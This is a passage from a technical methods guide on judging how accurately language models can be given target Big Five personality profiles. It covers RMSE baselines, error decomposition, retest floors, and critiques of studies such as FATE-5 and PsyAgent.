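The natural comparison is with a method that ignores the target, such as always answering 50. In the worked example, that method misses by 20, 10, 30, 30 and 5 points, for an RMSE of 21.6, about twice the model's 10.5.

More generally, suppose that the targets for a trait have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Giving the same answer *c* every time produces

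RMSE = √(*s*² + (*c* − *m*)²)

The constant prediction with the lowest RMSE is the mean, and its RMSE is the standard deviation. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives an example from a competition to predict film ratings. Guessing the training data's mean, 3.6033, for every rating gave an RMSE of 1.0846, which is the standard deviation of those ratings. On a held-out set with a mean of 3.6736 and a standard deviation of 1.1274, the same guess gave an RMSE of 1.1296, which matches √(1.1274² + (3.6736 − 3.6033)²).

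The baseline therefore depends on how the researcher chose the targets:

| Targets for each trait | Constant answer | RMSE | Mean absolute error | An RMSE of 18 as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100, equally often | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 36% |
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, equally often | 50 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 53% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 50 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 62% |
| Human-like, standard deviation 17.5 | the mean | 17.5 | 14.0 | 103% |

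The 34.2 is the square root of 1,166.7, the average of the squared distances 2,500, 900 and 100. The 28.9 is 100/√12, the standard deviation of scores spread evenly over a 100-point range. The 14.0 assumes that human-like scores follow a bell curve. An RMSE of 18 is therefore good on the six-level targets, but it is not evidence of accuracy on human-like ones, where a constant guess does slightly better.

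Converting to percentiles also changes the baseline, because a population's percentile ranks are evenly spread from 0 to 100 by construction. For the same people and model, a mean baseline of 17.5 in converted scores would become 28.9 in percentiles.

On a percentile scale such as the one in *PsyAgent*, a score of 50 also differs from the score a model gets by giving the neutral answer, 3, to every item. If people average 3.2 on a trait with a standard deviation of 0.7, neutral answers put the model at about the 39th percentile. If people average 3.7, the same answers put it at about the 16th. A study that uses percentiles should compute both baselines.

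The midpoint is often too easy to beat when the targets are real people. In the high-openness sample of Di Cursi and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 0.62, always answering 50 would give an RMSE of about 35 points out of 100 if the mean was close to the median of 4.25. Always answering the mean would give 15.5, so a model with an error of 20 would beat the midpoint baseline but not the mean baseline. The mean should come from published norms or from profiles outside the test, since otherwise the baseline is calculated from the same scores it is tested on.

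Random guessing is even easier to beat than a constant guess. The main baseline of Di Cursi and colleagues draws a score at random from the distribution in a reference sample of more than 130,000 people. If the reference sample matches the people tested, both the guess and the target vary, so the expected RMSE is √2 times the standard deviation, or 24.7 instead of the 17.5 from always guessing the mean. Gemma's error on neuroticism was 0.65 when it had the posts and the whole questionnaire in one prompt, against 0.97 for the random draws. But the standard deviation in the sample was 0.75, so if scores were normally distributed, the best constant guess would have a mean absolute error of about 0.60, lower than Gemma's. Di Cursi and colleagues also computed constant baselines, which are the harder test.

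The model's default profile is another constant baseline, with a different value for each trait. Comparing its error with the error under the persona shows how much the persona adds to what the model would have answered without it.

All of these baselines should use the same targets the model was tested on. For random sets of 25 profiles, the error from always answering 50 is around 28.9, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between sets. A model whose error is half a point below 28.9 may therefore do no better than always answering 50 on its own targets.

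### ProfileAcc

*PsyAgent* reports ProfileAcc, which is 100 minus the mean absolute error, or 90 in the worked example. Because the two measures contain the same information, improvements in both count as one result, not two, as the paper acknowledges.

The drawback is that ProfileAcc looks like a percentage of correct answers. Its targets took six levels, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. Always answering 50 misses these by 30 points on average, which gives a ProfileAcc of 70 with no information about the target. The highest score in the paper's main comparison was below 73. Drawing one of the six levels at random would score 61. Always answering the midpoint would score 75 on targets spread evenly across the scale, and always answering the mean would score about 86 on human-like targets.

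A more informative number is the share of the baseline error that the method removes:

1 − (error / baseline error)

A ProfileAcc of 85 on six-level targets means an error of 15, compared with 30 for the constant baseline, so the method has removed half of the error. On human-like targets, the same 85 would be slightly worse than the baseline. If the share of error removed is zero, the method is no better than the baseline, and if it is negative, the method is worse. The calculation works equally well with RMSE.

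### Splitting the error into shift, spread and correlation

Two models with the same RMSE can have quite different faults, and splitting the mean squared error into two parts distinguishes them. If *d* = *p* − *t* is the error on one trait for each profile, then across many profiles the mean of *d*² equals the squared mean of *d* plus the variance of *d*.

The mean of *d* is the mean measured score minus the mean target. Its variance follows from the standard formula for a difference, where *s*ₚ and *s*ₜ are the standard deviations of the measured and target scores and *r* is their correlation:

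variance of *d* = *s*ₚ² + *s*ₜ² − 2*r* × *s*ₚ × *s*ₜ

Subtracting and adding 2 × *s*ₚ × *s*ₜ turns this into (*s*ₚ − *s*ₜ)² + 2 × *s*ₚ × *s*ₜ × (1 − *r*). The mean squared error is therefore

(mean difference)² + (*s*ₚ − *s*ₜ)² + 2 × *s*ₚ × *s*ₜ × (1 − *r*)

The opening term is the cost of scoring too high or too low overall. The middle one is the cost of spreading the scores too widely or too narrowly, and the last is the cost of imperfect correlation. (The identity is exact if the standard deviations divide by the number of profiles and not by one less.)

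Consider two invented models, tested on targets with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean measured score | 62 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of measured scores | 20 | 12 |
| Correlation with target | 1.00 | 0.833 |
| Cost of the shift | 144 | 0 |
| Cost of the wrong spread | 0 | 64 |
| Cost of imperfect correlation | 0 | 80 |
| Mean squared error | 144 | 144 |
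| RMSE | 12 | 12 |

Model A's scores are all exactly 12 points too high, so subtracting 12 from each removes the whole error. Model B has the right average but compresses the scores towards the middle and puts some profiles in the wrong order. Even after the best possible stretch and shift, its scores have an RMSE of 11.1, because rescaling can't restore information that the scores lack. Model A is therefore the better choice, but the RMSE alone doesn't show this.

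Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) prove the same identity in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* and note that it holds for any predictor. In the neural networks they studied, which were trained to predict numbers, the squared error often kept falling after the correlation had stopped improving, because training was still correcting the mean and the spread. A falling RMSE during persona training could have the same explanation, so the correlation is worth tracking too. Minimising RMSE can also produce a narrow spread, because compressing the scores reduces the error whenever the correlation is imperfect.

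Researchers should decompose the error separately for each trait. If a model scores 15 points too high on agreeableness and 15 too low on neuroticism, the two shifts cancel when the traits are combined in one calculation. The error then appears in the other two terms, and the researcher would look for the wrong fault.

The identity also applies across the five traits of a single profile. In the worked example, the target and measured profiles both average 53, but the target's standard deviation is 21.4 and the measured profile's is 11.7. This difference in spread accounts for 94 of the 110 points of mean squared error. The model got the order of the traits almost right, but its scores were too close to the average.

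### Facet errors that cancel

A domain score averages its facets, so facet errors with opposite signs cancel out. If a model's errors on the six facets of extraversion are +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1 on the five-point scale, they average zero and the domain score is exactly right. But the facet RMSE is 1, or 25 points on a 0–100 scale.

When every facet has equal weight, the mean squared error of the facets equals the squared domain error plus the variance of the facet errors within that domain. Facet RMSE therefore can't be lower than domain RMSE. If the six facet errors in a domain are independent and average zero, domain RMSE is smaller by a factor of √6, so a facet RMSE of 15 corresponds to a domain RMSE of about 6. A lower domain error in one paper than facet error in another is therefore not evidence of a better result unless both errors are recomputed at the same level.

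The baseline also differs between facets and domains. Drawing 30 facet targets independently and uniformly from 0 to 100 and averaging them into domains gives domain targets with a standard deviation of only 11.8, because high and low facets offset one another. Always answering 50 would then give a domain RMSE of 11.8 instead of 28.9. However, *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality (IPIP-NEO-120)* found that facets of the same domain generally rose and fell together in answers from 320,128 people. Independent facet targets are therefore a demanding test of control, but they don't represent a human population well.

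### The lowest error worth expecting

Real people's scores contain measurement error, and retesting the same people shows how large it is. If the mean and standard deviation stay the same between two sittings, only the correlation term of the decomposition remains. The RMSE between the sittings is then

*s* × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is now the retest correlation. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports the figures needed for a sample of students. The last column below applies the formula to them.

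| BFI-2 scale | Standard deviation (1–5) | Retest correlation | RMSE between sittings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.72 | .89 | 8.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.58 | .85 | 7.9 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | .85 | 6.6 |
| Assertiveness (facet) | 0.78 | .84 | 11.0 |
| Compassion (facet) | 0.62 | .72 | 11.6 |

A model that imitated a person perfectly, including the ordinary variation in their answers, would miss an earlier extraversion score by about 8 points. A model that predicted the person's long-run average exactly would miss by about 6, because only the earlier score would contain noise. A reported error well below 6 against real people is a reason to check for leaked answers.

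Short questionnaires leave little room between this floor and the mean baseline. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* cites six-week retest correlations for the TIPI ranging from .62 (openness) to .77 (extraversion). With a standard deviation of 17.5 points, these imply an RMSE between sittings of 12 to 15 points, compared with 17.5 for always guessing the mean. A study using ten items and real people would therefore struggle to distinguish an excellent imitation from a constant guess at the mean.

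The retest interval also affects the floor. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, which studies a related six-trait inventory, argues that retest results over many months reflect real personality change as well as measurement error. It favours an interval of about two weeks, and cites evidence that Big Five retest correlations hardly differ between two weeks and two months.

An invented target has no person to retest, so the error floor depends on the answer scale and on how much the model's scores vary between runs. That variation can be large. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports a default neuroticism score of 45.0 for Qwen-2.5-7B on a 50-item questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 18.1 across versions of the questionnaire. With that much variation, a single run would have an expected RMSE of about 18 even if the average score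 were exactly on target. On the IPIP-NEO-120, the standard deviation was 9.0. These figures are for default profiles, and a persona may make the answers more or less stable, so the floor for an assigned profile has to be measured with repeated runs with the persona in place.

### What correlation, slope and cosine similarity add

Correlation can be high even when the error is large, as in the tests by Cho and colleagues, because a uniform shift or rescaling of the scores doesn't affect it. For example, it stays the same if you add 20 points to every score or halve every score's distance from 50.

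Correlation also rises when the targets are more widely spread. Suppose a model's scores differ from their targets by random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The correlation would be about .89 for evenly spread targets and .76 for human-like ones, although the RMSE would be 15 in both cases. A correlation from a test that sweeps one trait from 0 to 100 will therefore tend to overstate how well a model distinguishes between ordinary people.

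Di Cursi and colleagues avoid correlation because it can be low even when the errors are small, if the scores fall in a narrow range. They are right, but this is a reason to report both error and correlation. If the errors are small and the correlation is near zero, the model is probably scoring everyone near the average rather than distinguishing one person from another.

The **slope** of the line that predicts the measured score from the target is *r* × *s*ₚ/*s*ₜ. Model A above has a slope of 1 and Model B 0.5, so raising Model B's target by 10 points raises its score by only 5 on average. The slope is probably the most useful number after RMSE for a developer who wants to set a trait, but it doesn't measure a constant shift or the scatter around the line.

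**Correlation within a profile.** Some researchers compute a correlation across the traits of one profile instead of across profiles. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* defends this for comparing personality profiles, partly because it does not depend on the units of measurement. However, two profiles correlate perfectly whenever one is a stretched or shifted version of the other. With only five traits, the result can also depend on the arbitrary choice of which end of a trait gets the high score. For example, a target of (80, 80, 80, 80, 20) and a measured profile of (60, 60, 60, 60, 40) have a correlation of 1 and an RMSE of 20. If the researcher replaces neuroticism with emotional stability, the profiles become five 80s and five 60s. The RMSE is still 20, but the correlation is undefined because neither profile varies.

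**Cosine similarity** treats each profile as an arrow in five dimensions and measures the angle between the two arrows. A value of 1 means they point the same way. Multiplying every score in a profile by the same positive number has no effect, so (40, 20, 30, 40, 25) is a perfect match for (80, 40, 60, 80, 50).

Cosine similarity on raw scores is best left out, mainly because scores from 0 to 100 are never negative, which makes any two profiles look alike. In the worked example, the model's cosine similarity is .98, but a model that always answered 50 would get .93. Two models in the *PsyAgent* experiments had the same cosine similarity of .84 even though their RMSEs were 58.7 and 33.5, and always answering 50 would have scored about .83 against the same six-level targets. Subtracting 50 from every score before computing the cosine helps, because agreement then depends on being on the correct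 side of the midpoint, and the result is the same whether the trait is scored as neuroticism or emotional stability.

### What to report

| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Targets | How they were chosen, the scale (converted scores or percentiles), and the mean and standard deviation for each trait |
| Error | Pooled RMSE overall and for each trait, with mean absolute error for comparison with other papers |
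| Baselines | Midpoint, mean and default profile, all on the same targets and combined in the same way |
| Type of fault | For each trait, the mean difference, both standard deviations, the correlation and the slope |
| Range | Error for low, middling and high targets |
| Facets | Facet RMSE with its own baseline, if the persona specifies facets |
| Floor | Standard deviation between runs and, for real people, the error implied by the retest correlation |

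## Judging claims that a method gives a model the intended personality

A paper that introduces a method for giving models a personality usually has a table in which that method has the lowest error. This result can mislead if the researchers trained the method on something close to the test, wrote the persona from the questionnaire they later measured it with, tried too few profiles, or left out the score that a constant answer would get. FATE-5 is a good first case because its evaluation is better than most but still doesn't settle whether the model has the intended personality.

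### How FATE-5 works

FATE-5 puts a "soft prompt" in front of the user's text. The model converts each token of an ordinary prompt into a vector of numbers. A soft prompt supplies the vectors directly, so training can adjust them in tiny steps. A small network converts the five target scores into 64 of these vectors, and the language model's own weights stay fixed at this stage.

Cho and colleagues trained the network on about 46,000 dialogue examples. Roughly 30,000 came from the dataset in *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), where each speaker is high or low on a single trait. The rest were Reddit comments by people with known trait scores. After 300 of the 3,000 training steps, they added questionnaire answers to the training data. They drew 200 random profiles and trained the network on the answers that the BFI and IPIP-NEO-120 scoring keys imply for each one.

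The soft prompt made the model's dialogue less natural, so Cho and colleagues added another stage of training to try to fix this. The model wrote five candidate replies for each of 200 random profiles. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated how natural each reply was and estimated the speaker's five traits. The reward was the naturalness rating minus the RMSE between the estimated and target profiles. They then used direct preference optimization to train a small add-on to the language model to prefer the best reply over the worst.

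The table below gives the questionnaire error over 25 random profiles and the percentage of dialogues in which LLM judges correctly picked the speaker with more of a trait. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: RMSE | Judges correct | Gemma-2-9B: RMSE | Judges correct | OLMo-2-13B: RMSE | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 75.3% | 8.9 | 76.3% | 12.4 | 72.7% |
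| Target scores in the prompt | 20.7 | 63.7% | 18.0 | 65.3% | 25.4 | 51.3% |
| Activation steering | 28.8 | 77.3% | 28.6 | 74.3% | 26.8 | 80.3% |
| PsychAdapter | 28.8 | 77.0% | 39.8 | 78.7% | 27.3 | 69.7% |
| DPG | 28.5 | 66.7% | 30.8 | 63.0% | 28.7 | 69.7% |
| Always answering 50 | 28.9 | – | 28.9 | – | 28.9 | – |

Activation steering adds a vector for each trait to the model's activations as the model generates text. PsychAdapter trains a network to produce such vectors, and DPG trains a network to produce small changes to the model's weights.

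On the questionnaires, FATE-5 removed between 57% and 69% of the baseline error, and numeric prompting removed between 12% and 38%. Most of the other results are indistinguishable from always answering 50. PsychAdapter on Gemma did far worse, with an error of 39.8, close to the 40.8 that a method would get by drawing every trait score at random.

### Training on the test

FATE-5 was the only method in the table with questionnaire answers in its training data. PsychAdapter and DPG were trained on the same dialogues without those answers. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the soft prompt with the effect of the questionnaires. Adding the same questionnaire answers to the training data for PsychAdapter and DPG would help separate the two effects.

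Cho and colleagues retrained FATE-5 without the questionnaires, but they report only the dialogue scores for that version. On Llama, the judges' accuracy fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, which is about chance. This is good evidence that the questionnaire training taught the model something about conversation as well as how to fill in forms. But the soft prompt alone did worse than PsychAdapter and DPG, which had no questionnaires either. The questionnaire answers probably explain more of FATE-5's success than the soft prompt does, and the rival methods might have gained just as much from them.

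The two test inventories, the TIPI and the BFI-2, also share wording with the training inventories. More than a dozen of the BFI-2's 60 items appear word for word in the standard 44-item BFI, including "Is outgoing, sociable", "Tends to be disorganized" and "Has an assertive personality". The TIPI's "Disorganized, careless" and "Reserved, quiet" each combine adjectives from two BFI items. Cho and colleagues describe their results as transfer to unseen items, but only some of the BFI-2's items were unseen. The question format was new, since the training prompts always required a single digit and the test questions were conversational.

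Dropping the shared items and rescoring the saved answers would be a simple check that needs no new model runs. Reporting results for each inventory separately would also help, since the published RMSE combines them.

Removing shared wording would still leave part of the problem. All Big Five inventories cover much the same behaviour, and FATE-5 learned a general rule of identifying the trait an item measures and answering at the target level. Its RMSE of 8.9 on Gemma is close to the roughly 7 obtained by applying the rule mechanically. The questionnaire result may mostly show how well the model learned the rule.

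Large models can often apply that rule with no special training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four inventories, including the 44-item BFI. They gave each model a target score for an item and asked for the answer that would produce it. GPT-5 missed by 0.10 scale points on average and Llama-3.1-70B by 0.69, while random answers would miss by about 1.7 on a five-point scale. The models were also very good at naming the trait an item measures, with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1.

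Han and colleagues treat this as contamination, in which the models saw the inventories during their original training. The evidence that models remember the exact items is weaker. When asked to recall an item from its number, the average model produced text no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 was an exception, filling in the missing keyword for 79% of items. Naming the trait that "Is talkative" measures also requires only knowing English. Whether the skill comes from memory or understanding, a capable model can hit a target score without behaving like the persona outside the inventory.

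The FATE-5 results are limited evidence about current models because the comparison used small models, and numeric prompting is likely to work much better on a frontier model. A developer should measure that simple baseline on the intended model before training anything.

### When the questionnaire and the judges disagree

In the dialogue test, two copies of the model received independent random profiles and talked for ten turns about a topic meant to bring out one trait (for example, a stressful deadline for neuroticism). Three LLM judges chose the speaker who showed more of that trait. Each method had 100 dialogues per model, so the percentages have a standard error of about 4 points. Steering's 77.3% on Llama and FATE-5's 75.3% are effectively a tie.

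That tie is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire results, where FATE-5 had an error of 10.5 and steering had 28.8, no better than ignoring the target. The two measures conflict even more in other rows of the table. PsychAdapter on Gemma had the worst RMSE of all but the highest judges' accuracy for that model. Numeric prompting had the second-lowest RMSE on every model, but its judges' accuracy was the lowest or second-lowest each time.

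One reason is that the judges only had to put two speakers in order. Suppose a method conveys only whether a target is above or below 50. Two random targets fall on opposite sides of 50 half the time, and the judges would order all of those pairs correctly. They would have to guess the rest, so their accuracy would be 75%, about what FATE-5 and steering achieved. A model that makes every mildly extraverted persona extremely extraverted could do well on this test, though its RMSE would be poor.

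Steering may also affect prose more than ratings. Cho and colleagues extracted the steering vectors from prompts with open-ended questions. When the steered Llama had to answer questionnaire items with a digit, the correlation between target and score was only 0.15. The steered text was also barely readable. LLM judges rated its naturalness at 2.6 out of 100, and human raters at 20.2. Weaker steering might have produced better text but less obvious traits, so results from a single setting don't fairly summarize the method.

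RMSE is therefore a poor benchmark for how visible a personality is in conversation. It measures whether questionnaire answers are at the right level, which matters most to someone simulating survey respondents. A developer who wants a noticeably extraverted chatbot should give more weight to the dialogue test. Neither test shows whether a model with a target of 70 comes across as a 70 in conversation. To test that, judges would have to score each speaker from 0 to 100, and researchers would compute the error between those scores and the targets. Human judges should score at least a sample. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* found moderate to strong agreement between two LLM judges, but cautions that this doesn't establish agreement with people.

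FATE-5's most convincing result is that it made traits about as visible as steering did while keeping the dialogue much more natural. Its advantage over a plain prompt is less clear. Human raters identified the right speaker in 78.7% of judgments for FATE-5 and 73.3% for prompting, but they rated the prompted dialogues as more natural (74.4 versus 67.8). They saw only ten dialogues per method, so neither difference is reliable.

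### Improvements that don't reach the baseline

*PsyAgent* shows why a before-and-after comparison needs a constant-answer baseline. The method gives each persona a life history and typical behaviour in eight social settings, such as work, family and friendship, and fine-tunes small models on synthetic examples of these personas. The test used 1,000 random profiles from the 7,776 possible with six levels for each of the five traits, and percentile scores from the IPIP-NEO-120.

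| | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.7 | 49.9 | .84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with PsyAgent | 45.2 | 38.2 | .81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.5 | 28.8 | .84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with PsyAgent | 31.7 | 27.8 | .85 |
| Always answering 50 | 34.2 | 30.0 | .83 |

The last row is missing from the paper's own table, and it changes how the results look. The mean absolute error of the 1-billion-parameter model fell by 11.7 points, with a 95% interval of 10.5 to 12.9, so the improvement is real. But the model was still 8 points worse than a constant. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.8. This raised the share of the baseline error that it removed from 4% to 7%. (The RMSE baseline would be about 33.5 if the paper averaged the error across profiles instead of pooling it, which would put the untreated 3B model level with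 the constant.)

Cosine similarity rose for one model and fell for the other, so *PsyAgent* claims only lower percentile error. A plausible explanation for the fall is that the untreated 1B model gave nearly every persona very high scores. A model at the 100th percentile on every trait would have an RMSE of 60.6, a mean absolute error of 50 and a cosine similarity of about .83, close to the 1B model's results. Bringing such scores down to a more reasonable level does not in itself raise cosine similarity.

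Of the 20 models tested without PsyAgent, 17 had a mean absolute error above 30, including two with 70 billion parameters. When so many models do worse than a constant score would, the protocol is as likely to be at fault as the models. Using percentiles may be part of the cause. A model that answers 4 to most items for a mildly extraverted persona may land far above the intended percentile, because few people answer that consistently.

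The paper also removes one component at a time from the 3B version. Each removal lowered ProfileAcc from 72.2 to between 57.9 and 68.4, which is below the 71.3 that the same model scored without PsyAgent. This should not happen if each component simply added something useful. More likely, the fine-tuned model had come to depend on the full prompt format.

The better evidence for PsyAgent comes from human raters, who compared dialogues from the 3B model for 30 personas in three scenarios without knowing which version had written them. Their average rating for trait fidelity rose from 4.23 to 4.84 on a seven-point scale. As with FATE-5, a method can make a persona more recognisable to readers while barely changing its questionnaire error.

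### More stable but no more accurate

Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, tested whether models can pick up a personality from ordinary writing. They fine-tuned five models, from Gemma-2-2B to GPT-3.5, on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers were labelled high or low on each of the five traits. For each of the 32 possible profiles, the model wrote an essay in character and then answered items from the IPIP-NEO. It passed if all five of its trait scores fell on the correct side of 3, the middle of the scale.

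Fine-tuning reduced the variance of the answers by roughly 15% to 33%, but the models passed on only 0 to 3 of the 32 profiles, while guessing would pass on one. Rajput and colleagues also tried adding half of the questionnaire, with suitable answers, to the training data. Across 13 combinations of model and training method, the models passed 15 times out of 416 without the questionnaire and 16 times with it, compared with the 13 passes expected from guessing.

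This contrasts with FATE-5, where questionnaire training seems to have been decisive. Cho and colleagues trained the model to answer the questionnaire, whereas Rajput and colleagues put the answers in the prompt and trained the model to write the essay. Practice at answering a questionnaire may therefore matter more than exposure to one.

The fall in variance is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The study calculates variance across the 32 profiles, which should produce different answers. A model that followed every profile perfectly would have high variance, so part of the fall could mean that the personas became more alike.

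The test is also strict, because a model passes a profile only if it gets all five traits right. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently, would pass about 9% of profiles, or 3 out of 32. The results are therefore compatible with modest success on single traits. Rajput and colleagues are right that single-trait accuracy can hide failure on the whole profile, but all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial success. It also counts a score of 2.9 as a complete miss when the target is "high". RMSE avoids both problems if the targets are numbers.

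The untrained models give reason for caution about the whole result, because they also passed on only 0 to 3 profiles even though their prompts stated the profile outright. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that simple instructions moved Llama-3-8B's average BFI score to 4.7 for high traits and 2.0 for low ones. The essay study reversed the usual scale, so that 1 meant "very much like me" and 5 meant "not like me at all". Some models may have misread it, which would lower the pass rate even if they understood the persona.

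### Controlling single facets

A claim that a method controls individual facets needs to be tested facet by facet. In *Facet-Level Persona Control by Trait-Activated Routing with Contrastive SAE for Role-Playing LLMs*, Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector for each of the 30 facets from 15,000 short generated sentences. Each facet had 250 positive and 250 negative examples, paired so that both described the same situation with opposite behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find each facet's direction. For each question, the model first selects the relevant facets, and the system adds only those vectors.

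To test the method, Tang and colleagues had two models play 26 characters and answer 44 open-ended questions based on the BFI. GPT-4o scored the answers on the five domains. On questions set in a specific situation, both models got all five domains right for 88.5% of characters when the vectors were combined with a written persona. With the written persona alone, the figure was 30.7% for Qwen3-4B and 42.3% for Mistral-7B. The reported squared error for the combined method on Qwen appears to be a percentage of the squared scale range, which would make the RMSE about 15.5 points out of 100.

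These results are good evidence that the vectors help a model match a character's domain scores, but the evaluation contains no facet scores. If the assertiveness vector also made a character warmer and more cheerful, the extraversion score could still be right. The closest thing to a facet test is a classifier that sorted the generated sentences into 30 facets with an average F1 score of 78.4%. That result reflects the quality of the training data and doesn't show that the steered model can change one facet alone.

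A proper test would change the target for one facet, hold the other 29 constant, and score all 30 with an inventory such as the IPIP-NEO-120. It would report both the change in the chosen facet and the average change in the others. *Memory Inception* (2026), which steers models by editing their cached context, already reports the equivalent figures for domains. It includes a prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B to be more conscientious. The prompt would have looked successful if the study had measured only conscientiousness, which rose by 0.3 on the five-point scale, but the other traits drifted by 0.625.

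### Personas written from the test

Many persona prompts borrow their wording from personality questionnaires. Li and colleagues give the example "You are the life of the party", which is nearly identical to the well-known IPIP item "Am the life of the party". A model with that line in its prompt can agree with the item by matching the words, so its answer is not evidence that it would start conversations or dominate a meeting. Li and colleagues add that such descriptions make little sense for a model because it doesn't attend parties.

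The simplest precaution is to search the persona for phrases from the test inventory and remove or reword them. If the persona must contain questionnaire material, the test should use items about other behaviour in the same domain. Numeric personas avoid copied wording, but a capable model can still work out the answers from the trait names.

Li and colleagues trained their models on natural dialogue instead, which avoids the copying but doesn't settle how to score the result. Their targets were "high" and "low", so a more extreme score counted as better. On the BFI, Llama-3-70B averaged 5.0 for high traits and 1.6 for low ones when given instructions, and 5.0 and 1.3 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had a slightly stronger effect, but these scores don't show whether either method could produce a moderate 3.5.

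### How many profiles a comparison needs

With a small sample, equally good methods can appear to differ. When there are only 26 characters, each one is worth 3.8 percentage points, so the gap between the best method on Qwen (88.5%) and its closest rival (81.0%) is only two characters. In a similar case, *PsyAgent* rightly does not claim superiority over a model trained on the BIG5-CHAT data. Its method beat that model by 1.1 points, but the comparison had only ten conditions and the interval ran from −0.1 to 2.3.

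A rough rule is enough to judge most tables of RMSEs. If the errors are roughly normal, centred on zero and independent, the standard error of an RMSE is the RMSE divided by √(2*n*), where *n* is the number of trait errors. With 25 profiles and five traits, *n* is 125 and the standard error is about 6% of the RMSE. For Llama, that gives standard errors of 0.7 points for FATE-5 and 1.3 for numeric prompting. The 10-point gap between them is much too large to be chance, even if errors within a profile are correlated. The 0.3-point gap between DPG and steering could easily be chance.

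Detecting small improvements takes far more profiles. If two methods have errors of about 20 and differ by 1 point, the standard error of the difference should be no more than 0.5 to detect it. That takes 1,600 trait errors per method, or 320 profiles. Testing both methods on the same profiles usually reduces the number needed.

A trained method's results can vary from one training run to the next, and testing more profiles doesn't measure that variation. Cho and colleagues used a single random seed, and Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration once. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether a method's lead is due to the method or to chance in a single run.

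## Checking whether answers follow the items or the answer scale

The IPIP-NEO-300 measures neuroticism with some statements that indicate a high level, such as "I worry about things", and others that indicate a low level, such as "I keep my cool". Suppose a model answers 4, meaning agreement, to both. The scorer leaves the first answer at 4 and flips the second to 2, so the mean is 3 and the converted score is 50. Scored separately, the worry item would give 75 and the other item 25. The two answers contradict each other, and the model may simply tend to answer 4 whatever the statement says, yet the combined score looks like that of a person with average neuroticism.

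The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with any statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for its size in surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that, on yes-or-no logic questions, some language models were strongly inclined to answer yes and others no.

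### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Bias shifts every answer up the scale if it is positive and down if it is negative.

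Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. If *F* is the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and *R* is the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items before flipping, then

*F* = trait + bias

*R* = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

The trait has opposite signs in the two equations and the bias has the same sign. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

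trait = midpoint + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − midpoint

Suppose a model's neuroticism answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is 3 + 1.2/2 = 3.6, or 65 on the 0–100 scale. The bias estimate is 7.2/2 − 3 = 0.6, or 15 points on that scale. The forward-keyed items alone would give a neuroticism score of 80, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give 50.

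The same equations give a test for a whole group of respondents. The correlation between the two means, *F* and *R*, is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out the noise, the correlation *r* equals the bias variance minus the trait variance, divided by their sum. The share of the variance due to bias is then (1 + *r*)/2.

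### How much bias default profiles contain

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 instruction-tuned models, with each item in a fresh conversation and the temperature at 0. They treated each model as one respondent and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. These are the correlations between the forward and reverse means:

| | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
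| All 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| The 51 models that varied their answers | +.63 | +.57 | +.74 | +.55 | +.59 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models, ranging from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, gave the same number to all 300 items, so this problem is not limited to the smallest models. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models can misread, but leaving out the items with negations barely changed the correlations.

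The 81–90% describes differences between models, and does not mean that bias makes up most of any one model's trait score. The share can be high because the biases vary a lot or because the traits vary little. Here, the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint and the biases spread widely in both directions. The calculation also uses raw answers, whereas normal scoring cancels most of the bias because 40% to 60% of the items in each IPIP-NEO-300 domain are reverse-keyed.

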